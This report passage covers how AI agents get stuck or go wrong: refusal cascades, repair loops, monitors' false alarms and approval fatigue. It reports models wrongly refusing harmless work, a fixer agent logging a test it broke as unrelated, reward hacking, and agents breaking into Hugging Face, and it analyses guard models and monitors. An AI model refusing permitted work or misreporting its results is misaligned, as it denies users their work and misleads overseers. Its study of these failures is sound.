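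Auto mode pauses and asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in total. Three in a row suggests a systematic cause because chance would almost never produce it. Suppose an agent attempts an action several times in each of a million sessions. If the guard wrongly blocks 0.4% of attempts at random, it would block the first two attempts in about 16 sessions and the first three in fewer than one. Suppose also that in 100 of the sessions the guard lacks some fact, such as who owns a server, and blocks every attempt. After two denials, there is still about a one in seven chance that both were random errors. After three, the chance that all were random is less than one in a thousand.

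The systematic cause of repeated blocks may be a real danger, such as an agent that keeps trying to delete something it shouldn't, or it may be information the guard lacks. Anthropic's documentation gives missing information as the usual explanation. A person can tell which it is and fix it, while a fourth attempt would probably be blocked like the first three.

The limit of 20 covers agents that alternate between blocked and permitted actions and so never get three denials in a row. Random errors alone would take about 5,000 checks on average to reach it. In the project where the guard wrongly blocks 20% of actions, an agent would reach it after about 100 checks, halfway through a 200-check task.

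These limits are less useful when nobody is there to answer. The original design ended an unattended run once it reached a limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This prevents one missing permission from ending an overnight run, but it also lets the agent keep accumulating denials, so an unattended run needs a separate limit on its steps or cost.

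Claude Code doesn't count a denial towards either limit if it happened because another safety filter blocked the guard's own request. This makes sense because the guard never evaluated the action.

### Wrongful refusals in current models

Models much stronger than Li and Zhao's also refuse harmless work. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark that sets research tasks for AI agents, describes preliminary tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own working files for untrusted code that needed a malware check and refused to edit them, which prevented any progress on the task. The researchers added a note to every agent's instructions saying that the files belonged to it, but Opus 4.7 still refused in one run.

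The most systematic evidence concerns biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with protein design, sending each request to each model five times. The requests came in sets of three that differed mainly in how dangerous the target protein was. Some models refused less than 1% of the requests and one refused about 95%. Two thirds of the requests involved dangerous organisms or toxins, so these aren't false positive rates.

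A better measure is the share of the most dangerous requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. This difference was 65% lower for Opus 4.7 than for earlier versions. Opus 4.7 was no better at catching the dangerous requests, which suggests it refused many more of the harmless ones. The researchers also cite a test of agents on protein design in which three of six leading models refused every task. A refusal at any step ends such a project, because each step needs the result of the one before.

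Weidener and colleagues also found signs that these refusals had a systematic cause. Almost all (99.8%) of the Anthropic models' refusals had the same reason code, which the researchers attribute to a few standard templates rather than separate judgements. They also tried four other versions of the general instructions that accompany each request, using a smaller set of requests. Refusal rates for the two Anthropic models in this test varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those for three other companies' models varied by 27 to 87 points. Rewording the instructions might therefore get a refused task done on some models but was unlikely to do so on Claude.

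Anthropic has sometimes deliberately accepted wrongful refusals. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that a more precise filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, which makes a false positive much less harmful because the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. In August 2026, a retrained filter reduced switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

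A single wrongful refusal can disable a whole conversation. The technology writer Mike Loukides had used Claude daily for a couple of months to make a digest of technology news from about a dozen well-known sites. One day the safety filter on Claude Sonnet 5 flagged his saved instructions as a possible cybersecurity risk. When he asked why, Claude pointed to a description it had written of one site, which mentioned "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting".

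Loukides changed the wording, but the original session kept refusing every request, including one to store the corrected file. The corrected instructions worked in a new session. Claude said the filter judges the entire conversation, which still contained the old description. A model's account of its own filter isn't strong evidence, but Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* likewise warns developers that refusals will continue until they reset the conversation. An agent that adds each retry to the same conversation keeps the text that caused the refusal, so it may be refused indefinitely.

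### A refusal as its own kind of result

Software should receive a refusal as a separate kind of result, not as an error. Retrying is often a reasonable response to an error, because the service failed to process the request, but a refusal means that the service processed the request and declined it. When one of Anthropic's safety filters refuses a request, the company's API returns a successful response labeled "refusal", usually with a category such as biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic tells developers that resending a request to the same model will usually bring another refusal.

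Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists other labels, including one for an answer that reached its length limit. With separate labels, an agent's software can respond to each result according to its likely cause:

| Result | Likely cause | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Overload error | Too little capacity | Wait, then retry within a retry budget |
| Malformed command | A mistake of form | Return the error message and ask again, a few times at most |
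| Answer cut short | The length limit | Raise the limit or ask the model to continue |
| Refusal by a safety filter | Something in the conversation | Remove or reword it, or use another approved model |
| Denial by a guard model | A risky action, or a guard that lacks information | Try a safer action, and ask a person after three denials in a row |

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a setting that automatically passes a refused request to another Claude model. It applies only to refusals by safety filters, so an overload doesn't divert traffic to the second model. The service keeps a record for about an hour of which model answered, and sends later turns of the conversation straight to that model to avoid a predictable refusal each time. If the second model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal, so developers need to reserve enough capacity for the refusals they expect.

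The choice of second model matters for safety. Anthropic's recommendation depends on the category of the refusal, and for some categories it recommends no second model. A developer who writes a simpler rule, such as trying models from different companies until one complies, may remove the protection altogether. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any well-designed model should refuse and sent each one to each model five times. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of the 75 attempts. A chain that ends with one of these models would block almost none of these requests.

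If refusals are labelled as successes, a monitor that counts only errors will miss them. An agent service could refuse half its users' tasks while its error rate stayed at zero, so developers need to track the refusal rate separately. Refused requests also count against a customer's rate limit, so a refusal cascade can use up the allowance that other tasks need. Anthropic also charges for some refused requests.

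Software can't respond to a safeguard it can't detect. Fable 5 originally had a safeguard, hidden from users, against helping to develop rival AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and decided to make the safeguard visible. The company also warned that users might get more false positives while it refined its filters.

Software for running agents can follow the same rule by default. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for testing AI models, standard agents stop when a filter refuses, unless the developer has turned on retries for refusals. According to Anthropic's documentation, the final result of a run in its toolkit for building agents includes the label from the last response, so a developer can check whether a failed task ended in a refusal.

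These labels don't cover every refusal. When the model itself declines, as SecAlign's models did, it replies in ordinary text, which the software may process only as a reply without a valid command. A developer can give the model a "decline" command that includes a reason, so the software can recognise the refusal. A model that acts as if it has no tools may not use that command either, so the software should also stop after two or three consecutive replies without a valid command and show the user the model's last reply instead of reporting a timeout.

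## Checks and repairs that set themselves off again

In a repair loop, a check finds a fault, a repair changes the work, and the change sets off the check again. The agent looks active because it changes something on every pass, unlike an agent in a refusal cascade, which keeps sending nearly the same request. The loop is useful as long as each repair reduces the number of faults, but many systems don't measure whether the number is falling.

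Suppose one check rejects lines of more than 80 characters and another rejects web addresses split across two lines. A document contains a 90-character address. The agent splits it and fails the second check, then rejoins it and fails the first. Each repair removes one fault and adds one, so R is exactly 1 and the loop never ends by itself.

### Asking again until the output parses

Software often needs a model's answer in an exact format so that it can parse it, which means reading it into separate fields. When parsing fails, the usual remedy is to ask again. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, found a version of this with no cap in LiteRAG, a public project whose planner asks a language model for a plan:

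1. The program marks the plan as unsuccessful and repeats the following steps until the mark changes.
2. It calls the model and tries to parse the reply.
3. If parsing fails, it discards the error and calls the model again.
4. If parsing works but the program rejects the plan, it marks the plan as unsuccessful and calls the model again.

Nothing limits the number of attempts, the time or the tokens. A developer could easily miss this in testing, because one more call usually fixes an occasional malformed reply. But if a request always produces a plan the program rejects, the calls continue until somebody stops the program.

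Anthropic's release notes describe a bug in Claude Code, since fixed, that let the model keep resubmitting its formatted output indefinitely after a submission had succeeded.

### Fixes that break working code

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a test of three agents working in sequence. One wrote code, the second reviewed it, and the third, the fixer, acted on the review. In one task, Claude Opus correctly repaired the way a web browser read colour values. The reviewer asked for more tests. The fixer, which used the weaker Claude Sonnet, added them but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. It ran the tests, saw the failure, logged it as unrelated to its changes and finished.

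The code had passed every test before the review, so the review and the fix together caused the failure. To see how often this happens, Imbue took 15 tasks in which the first agent's code was already correct. The reviewer raised issues in eight of them, six of which were requests for more tests. One task got worse after the fixer dealt with the comments. Because all the code was correct at the start, this experiment could show a drop in the score but not a gain. The review helped in other tasks, and the average score across all trials did not change significantly.

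Longer reviews led to more damage. In one task, the fixer received a short summary of three faults, changed four lines and left the score at 16 out of 17 tests. When it received the full comments on the same faults, it changed 113 lines across eight files and the score fell to 8. Imbue found that letting the fixer skip difficult issues eliminated the worst regressions.

Each fixer ran only once, so these are cases of a single harmful repair, not a loop. There seems to be no public first-hand account of an agent endlessly breaking one test after another. The nearest is joshtronic's *Observations From Building a PR Review Loop* (2026), in which a reviewing agent kept requesting changes to large submissions. The reviewer took the code's written description very seriously, and each round of changes moved the code further from it, giving the reviewer something new to object to. This continued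 until the loop called in the developer.

For security, the reviewer saw only the changed lines, and many of its objections concerned things it could not check. The developer kept that restriction but explained it to the agent doing the work, which could then fix each objection, dismiss it with evidence or pass it to a person. More exchanges now end in approval.

### Checks started by their own output

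Coding agents let users install hooks, small programs that run at set moments. A hook that runs when the agent tries to finish can block it and send it back to work. To prevent endless blocking, the agent's software normally turns on a flag when an attempt to finish follows an earlier block. In Google's Gemini CLI the flag stayed off, so hooks that relied on it blocked every attempt. Aarchi-07 (2026), in *fix(hooks): propagate stopHookActive in AfterAgent retry path*, traced the fault to a retry routine that did not pass the flag on.

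The first version of the repair would have corrupted a counter and could have stopped hooks, including the overactive check it was meant to fix, from running for the rest of the session. An automated reviewer caught the problem and a maintainer confirmed it.

A monitor can also respond to its own output as if it came from someone else. Claude Code can watch a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) and respond to people's comments on it. Mercer's *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments?* describes a bug report from August 2026 in which Claude Code answered a comment, then treated its answer as a new comment and tried to address that too. The user saw this four times in one session. Claude Code posts through the user's account, so the author's name doesn't show which comments are automated.

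Claude Fast's *Claude Code Hook Loops* describes the same mistake first-hand. The company, which sells add-ons for Claude Code, wrote a hook to make sure agents sent a report before going idle. The hook was supposed to remind an agent at most twice, but it sent five reminders and kept going. It checked for a report sent since the agent's last assignment, but the conversation log stored the hook's reminders in the same form as assignments, so the hook treated its own reminder as a new assignment with no report.

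### Tracing loops that have no effective limit

Hou and colleagues call this kind of failure an infinite agentic loop. They define it as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls, agent runs or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. "Infinite" means nothing in the code guarantees that the loop will end, even if most runs finish quickly. Repetition alone isn't a fault, since agents normally work in loops.

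An ordinary search for loops in source code would miss many of these. A developer may register a tool in one file, and the framework (a ready-made library for building agents) may call it from another. The team's scanner, IAL-Scan, reconstructs these hidden links:

1. It reads a project's Python code and records the model calls, tool calls, retries, limits and places where stored history grows. It translates the terms of eight frameworks into one common set.
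2. It draws a graph with an arrow from each operation to whatever can run after it, including the steps that the framework adds.
3. It looks for groups of operations in which every member can lead back to every other, since these can repeat.
4. It keeps the groups that an agent can reach and that make costly calls or enlarge the history. It drops harmless kinds of repetition, such as reading a long list page by page.
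5. It works out what decides whether the loop continues, such as the model's output or an error, and whether a limit covers the whole loop.
6. A language model, GPT-5.5, filters out doubtful cases, and two of the researchers review the rest by hand.

In the fifth step, an exit doesn't count as a limit if it depends on what the model returns. NVIDIA's example code for a virtual assistant leaves its loop when the model returns text or a tool call. If the reply is empty, the program adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no cap on retries. The loop will usually stop after a retry or two, but only because models usually produce text.

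A limit must also cover the loop that repeats. Suppose an agent may take at most ten turns per run, and an evaluator sends its work back for another run whenever the quality is too low. The ten-turn limit doesn't restrict how many runs the evaluator can start.

Claude Code's protection against stuck hooks has a similar gap. Mensch's *Cap your AI assistant's retry storms before the gate becomes the problem* describes faulty hooks that blocked the agent each time it tried to finish, which could go on all night if nobody was watching. Anthropic then changed Claude Code to end the turn after eight consecutive blocks. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, the count returns to zero whenever the agent calls a tool. An agent that makes a useless edit after every block may therefore never reach eight.

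Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 projects. Tracing produced 340 candidate loops, the language model reduced them to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of those, in 47 projects. The largest group, 17 of the 68, was retries without a limit. In the six false alarms, the scanner had found a real loop but missed the limit that stopped it, such as a framework's default of three rounds.

The 0.7% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many agent projects have such loops. The sample contained only public Python projects built with the eight frameworks, and commercial code may be better or worse. The scanner also misses loops. The researchers found seven more by reviewing the alerts of two other AI-based methods. They ran those methods only on the 264 projects that already had candidates, and did not look for missed loops in the other 6,285. Repeat runs of the scanner found 64 and 60 of the 68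 loops because the language model's filtering varied.

The study also left out loops whose lack of progress can't be seen in the code, such as an agent rewriting the same paragraph forever. Its confirmed findings are cases where the code allows endless repetition, whether or not anyone has seen it happen. The share of agent runs that get stuck could therefore be far above or far below 0.7%, and estimating it would require records of actual runs.

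### What each extra round costs

A loop becomes more expensive as it continues because agents usually resend the whole conversation to the model each time. Suppose the history starts at 5,000 tokens and each round adds 2,000. Round k sends 5,000 + 2,000(k − 1) tokens, and the total for n rounds is

5,000n + 1,000n(n − 1) = 1,000n² + 4,000n.

Ten rounds use 140,000 tokens and fifty use 2.7 million, about 19 times as many. If the model can accept 200,000 tokens at once, the loop can run for 98 rounds before the history no longer fits, using about 10 million tokens in total. LiteRAG's kind of retry uses fewer tokens if the request stays the same length, since fifty rounds at 5,000 tokens each use 250,000.

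Many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. If re-read tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the fifty rounds cost as much as about 363,000 ordinary tokens. The discount makes a long loop cheaper but doesn't remove the squared term. In *WARNING*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported using about 96 million tokens, including 82.9 million of re-read context and only about 800,000 of output. The user blamed a software loop, but the figures alone don't prove this, since long agent sessions re-read a lot of text even when they work.

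Agents can keep their history short by compressing it into a summary, but the summary may omit what they have already tried. In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent described how it announced some fixes, compressed its history, and then announced essentially the same fixes again. The run used up the user's weekly allowance.

### Whether models improve when they correct themselves

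Another round of revision may be worthwhile if it is likely to improve the answer. In 2023 the evidence on this was mixed. Madaan and colleagues reported that models could improve some answers by criticising them, while Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks unless the researchers supplied feedback based on the correct answers. That feedback is a large advantage, because a model that revises only its wrong answers can't lower its score. An agent at work has no answer key, so its revisions can also spoil right answers.

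Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested how five newer models revise their own answers without outside feedback. Each model answered a question and then revised its answer, in some tests after writing a critique. One task was to set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula holds, which is hard to do but easy to check. Another was a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions. The table gives percentages of all questions.

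| Model and task | Right at first | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, formulas | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large, formulas | 34.6% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 85.1% |

Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on formulas, on average across the models. It also raised the five models' combined score on every benchmark, which is more encouraging than the 2023 findings. But the researchers chose tasks on which they thought revision might help, and they did not test writing or programming.

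If the loop continues, the result depends on a, the chance that a revision corrects a wrong answer, and b, the chance that it spoils a right one. If both stay constant, the share of right answers approaches a/(a + b), regardless of where it started. On the reasoning questions, Claude Haiku corrected 20% of its wrong answers and spoiled 38% of its right ones, which gives a long-run share of 34%. It started at 35%, so further rounds would change many answers without improving the share that were right. On formulas, b was zero, so each round could bring the score closer to 100%.

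In practice the chances change, because a model tends to correct the easiest errors first. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance did settle at a stable level under repeated self-correction, across various tasks and models. A model's willingness to revise doesn't show that it is improving. In a word game, Claude Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell by a tenth. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-corrections in small models were associated with lower accuracy.

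Software can use an outside signal, such as a test or a parser, to detect whether a revision has made things worse. If it keeps the earlier version when that happens, b falls to almost zero for anything the signal measures. The signal is much less useful when the model decides what it means, as when Imbue's fixer explained away a failing test.

### Giving the loop an end

The simplest protection is a single limit on the whole path, because separate limits multiply. Suppose an agent may take ten turns per attempt, a validator may send the work back five times, and a reviewer may send it back four times. Counting the first attempt at each stage, the total can reach 10 × 6 × 5, or 300 turns. If every part of the system draws on one allowance of 30 turns, the work stops at 30 wherever the loop is. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks provide such budgets by default, pass them along the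 path, and also limit the size of the history.

The count also has to persist when the loop restarts. Claude Fast found that a simple version of its hook, which deletes the counter when it reaches two, would allow two more reminders the next time the agent goes idle. The company's hook instead permanently records that it has stopped reminding that agent, and logs the missing report.

A limit stops useful and useless work alike, so it helps to measure progress as well. Suppose 12 tests fail at the start. The software records the lowest number of failures so far and stops after three rounds in a row without a new low. There can be at most 12 new lows, so the loop ends within 36 rounds, and a loop that makes no progress ends after three. The record should be kept outside the conversation, where compression can't erase it, and the agent must not be able to edit or delete the tests. Some good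 repairs don't change the test score, as when one of Imbue's fixers stopped a program from repeating its set-up at every call. The software can keep such a change but count it as a round without progress.

If a repair makes a passing test fail, the software should restore the previous version before the agent tries again. Otherwise the next repair starts from damaged code and may have to fix both the old fault and the new one. This rule would have preserved the colour fix, because the software would have rejected the new rounding however the fixer judged the failed test. But rollback must not depend on the broken component, as it did in Amazon's DNS automation.

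Rollback can't unsend an email or a payment. A better approach for these actions is to make them safe to repeat, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting a customer's balance to $50 is safe to repeat, but adding $50 is not. An agent can often make the second kind safe by attaching a unique label to each request, provided the receiving service ignores repeat requests with the same label.

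Checking first whether someone has already acted is less reliable. timetobuildbob's *Three Race Conditions and an Elegant Insight* describes an agent that posts comments asking an outside service to review code. Two sessions of the agent checked for an existing request at about the same time, found none, and each posted one. In the incident that exposed this, the agent left eight unwanted comments on one pull request. The fix added a lock, so that only one session at a time could check and post, and a search for the service's acknowledgement. An hour later the agent posted three more duplicates elsewhere. timetobuildbob's *How I Debugged My Own Spam* attributes these to another check, which allowed the agent to post when the check itself failed.

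Marking automated changes prevents a system from responding to itself. Claude Fast's hook now begins its reminders with a fixed phrase and skips them when it reads the log. Mercer's workaround for Claude Code looks for the full label at the end of its automated replies, because searching for the product's name alone would also discard real comments that mention it. The agent still uses a turn to read each of its own replies, because the monitor passes the reply on before the workaround acts.

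If the software ignores every marked change, however, nobody checks the automated repairs, and such repairs broke correct code in Imbue's test. It is safer to let a marked change start the check but not another repair, and to send any new fault to a person. nickpclarke's *Autonomous PR Review Loop* is a working design close to this. Three named review programs may comment on Claude's changes, and Claude's own commits and comments can't restart the loop. The system requests at most one repair per version of the code and hands the work to a person after three rounds.

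## Alert storms and approval fatigue

Many of the remedies described so far send difficult cases to people, and this can overload them much as retries overload a database. An alert storm is a burst of more alerts than the people or systems receiving them can handle. Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them carefully, which people develop after a long run of harmless requests.

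False alerts do harm when they hide real ones. Suppose a team has 20 hours a day to review alerts, enough for 400 at three minutes each. Its monitor raises 100 alerts a day, five of them real, and the team reads them all. The company then adds a second monitor, which raises about 4,000 false alerts and eight real ones a day, and puts all the alerts in one queue. The team can now read about a tenth of the queue. If it picks alerts at random, it finds one or two of the 13 real ones, down from five before. The second monitor has caused an iatrogenic failure, even though it detects things the first one missed.

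### How an accurate monitor raises thousands of false alerts

The second monitor in this example is fairly accurate. It has the rates that Anthropic measured for the guard model in Claude Code, which caught 83% of harmful actions and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. It raises so many false alerts because harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents carry out a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful:

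1. The monitor catches 83% of the 10, or about 8.
2. It wrongly flags 0.4% of the other 999,990, or about 4,000.
3. At three minutes each, these alerts take 200 hours to review, a full day's work for 25 people.

Only about one alert in 480 is real, so the reviewers work for 24 hours for each harmful action they find.

Let b be the base rate (the share of actions that are harmful), s the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and f its false positive rate. The share of alerts that are real is then

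bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

When harmful actions are rare, the share of alerts that are real is close to bs/f, where b is the fraction of actions that are harmful, s is the fraction of harmful actions the monitor catches, and f is the false positive rate. Catching all ten of a day's harmful actions instead of eight would add only two real alerts, and about one alert in 400 would be real. If the monitor still caught eight, making half the alerts real would require cutting the false positive rate from 0.4% to about 0.0008%, or about one wrong flag in 120,000 harmless actions.

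Claude Code avoids most of this work because its guard blocks actions instead of alerting a person. A company that sent the same flags to human reviewers would need all 200 hours.

The table shows how the workload changes with more checks and with a higher base rate. The rates for the guard's two stages come from Anthropic. The third check is a hypothetical one that dismisses 95% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones.

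| Monitor | Harmful actions per million | False alerts | Real alerts | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard's first stage only | 10 | 85,000 | 9 | 4,250 |
| Both stages | 10 | 4,000 | 8 | 200 |
| Both stages and a third check | 10 | 200 | 7 | 10 |
| Both stages | 1,000 | 4,000 | 830 | 241 |

The second stage removes 95% of the review work but also discards about one real alert a day, which is worthwhile if people have to read the alerts. A third check could help just as much, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first two.

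OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that check the company's own agents before any human responds: probes that read the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. These layers may not all perform as well as the third check in the table. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

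A company can also raise the base rate by not checking actions that can do little damage. Claude Code's guard skips file reads, which change nothing, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. If such actions made up 80% of the million and none were harmful, the monitor would produce 800 false alerts instead of 4,000, and review would take 40 hours. The saving would probably be smaller, because the skipped actions are also the easiest to recognise as harmless.

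A monitor that does well in a test can do badly in service if the base rate of misbehaviour is lower there. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study of AI models that searched agents' logs for reward hacking, in which an agent games its scoring rule instead of doing the task. The auditors caught about 98% of the reward hacking but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches. A review team could probably cope when two in every five alarms are real. If reward hacking were a hundred times rarer, the same auditors would raise at least 3,000 false alarms for every 20 catches.

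### What the labs' own figures show

The number of blocks or alerts a monitor produces is a poor measure of how much harm it prevents. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a denial by the guard, and calls this evidence that the guard is "doing real work". But false positives alone could produce the same figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4% per check, a session with 26 independent checks has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Somebody would have to read a sample of the denials to find out how many were correct.

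Even a few cases can take a lot of work to read. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 transcripts to study. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that many ran to millions of tokens. If each had one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

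The investigators used AI to read the transcripts, which cost roughly $400,000. They also had to ask OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The AI could handle the volume, but they had to decide how far to trust its account of what the other agents had done, and they still had doubts when they finished.

### One fault and many alarms

The 4,000 false alerts in the example average fewer than three a minute. In real systems, alerts tend to arrive in bursts, because many monitors cover components that depend on one another.

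If 40 services use one database and each has three monitors, for errors, slow responses and failed health checks, a database failure can send engineers 120 alerts about the services and one about the database. The database alert may also come last. If it waits for five minutes of trouble to avoid false alarms, while the service alerts wait for only one minute, engineers will see the symptoms before the cause. All 121 alerts are correct, so a lower false positive rate wouldn't help.

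In October 2025, Amazon's engineers needed 15 minutes to find the useful alarm among hundreds. An AI system can produce a similar burst of alerts after a change to the instructions its agents share. If the new instructions lead every agent to start with a harmless command that a guard doesn't recognise, the guard may flag it in thousands of sessions within minutes.

### Milford Haven and the limits on alarms

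Refineries, chemical works and other process plants had alert storms long before AI companies did. The best-known case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation report in 1997.

According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, an electrical storm disturbed the plant that morning, and lightning started a fire. Operators shut down most of the connected units but tried to keep one running. A vessel's outlet valve in that unit was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling the vessel with flammable liquid, which escaped through the pressure relief system into a flare line that could not handle it. About five hours after the trouble began, a pipe failed and released 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons,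 which exploded. The fires burned until the evening of July 26.

Operators faced a barrage of alarms throughout those five hours. HSE's investigators counted 275 in the last 11 minutes, which two operators had to recognise and deal with. That is about one every two and a half seconds, so even an operator who did nothing else could hardly have read them.

HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, though the alarms did not start this accident. HSE also found that the plant was poorly maintained, that its owners had modified it without assessing the consequences, and that the control screens gave no overview of the process. A few well-chosen alarms would probably have given the operators a better chance of noticing the full vessel.

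HSE then commissioned research on alarms in the chemical and power industries. It became the main basis for EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by an association of companies that use industrial equipment. An American standard, ISA 18.2, and an international one, IEC 62682, adopted similar limits. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* recognises the British edition of the international standard as good practice. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings the limits together:

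| Measure, for each operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. An average of one alarm in ten minutes gives an operator time to assess the situation, act, and see the plant respond before the next alarm.

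Plants have often far exceeded these limits. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso plant where operators dealt with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day; one every ten minutes would be 144. During one incident, investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift.

The IChemE Safety Centre notes that other industries need to adjust the figures to their own conditions. A reviewer of AI alerts doesn't usually have to wait for equipment to cool down, so three minutes may be enough where a plant operator needs ten. If each of the 4,008 alerts needed ten minutes, review would take 668 hours a day instead of 200. A company should therefore measure how long each alert takes to review before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

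### A hospital model that flagged the wrong patients

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on alerts from prediction models, because researchers can compare the alerts with what later happened to patients. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and patients developed sepsis in about 7% of them.

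At the study's threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis. That share is far higher than the one in 480 flags that were correct in the AI example, even though the sepsis model's false positive rate was 17% instead of 0.4%, because sepsis had a much higher base rate, at 7%.

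Even a correct alert is of little use if the doctor already knows about the problem. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model missed 1,709 and flagged only 183 whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

The number of alerts can also change with conditions, even if nobody changes the model. In a second study, Wong and other researchers counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, probably because many of the remaining patients had COVID-19, which shares some signs with sepsis. The University of Michigan turned the alerts off in April 2020.

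Later studies of the model had mixed results. Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that it did about as well as chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had recognised the illness. Much of its apparent accuracy came from records of tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in one emergency department, where they showed the alerts to doctors and pharmacists for half of the patients. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others.

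The results are compatible, since an alert can speed up treatment by reminding staff of something they half suspect. In the trial, the alert also went to specific people whose job was to get the antibiotics started. These studies show how much staff attention a weak model can take up, and that the same model may be worth having in one department but not in another. None of them shows that the alerts harmed patients.

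### An experiment with 1,053 testers

An agent that asks permission for each command makes similar demands on its user. Anthropic published an experiment on this in August 2026, when it made guard-model review (auto mode) the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

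The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode had let through.

A second opinion can also add little. If every command had needed approval from both the guard and the tester, they would have blocked 943 commands, six more than the guard alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the guard blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed, so the missed commands were apparently harder for people to catch too.

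Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The drop looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Shorter sessions and more breaks therefore wouldn't fix most of the problem.

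Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial setting. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database. Developers might read more carefully when their own work is at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment also measured only how each side handled dangerous commands. A guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a low false positive rate, which Anthropic had measured separately. These limitations can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but the comparison is with inattentive reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

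### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. But the prompts do seem to wear people down. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (instructions typed directly to the computer) or had bypassed permissions entirely. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Prompting too often can therefore lead users to turn the prompts off, even for the rare command that needs review.

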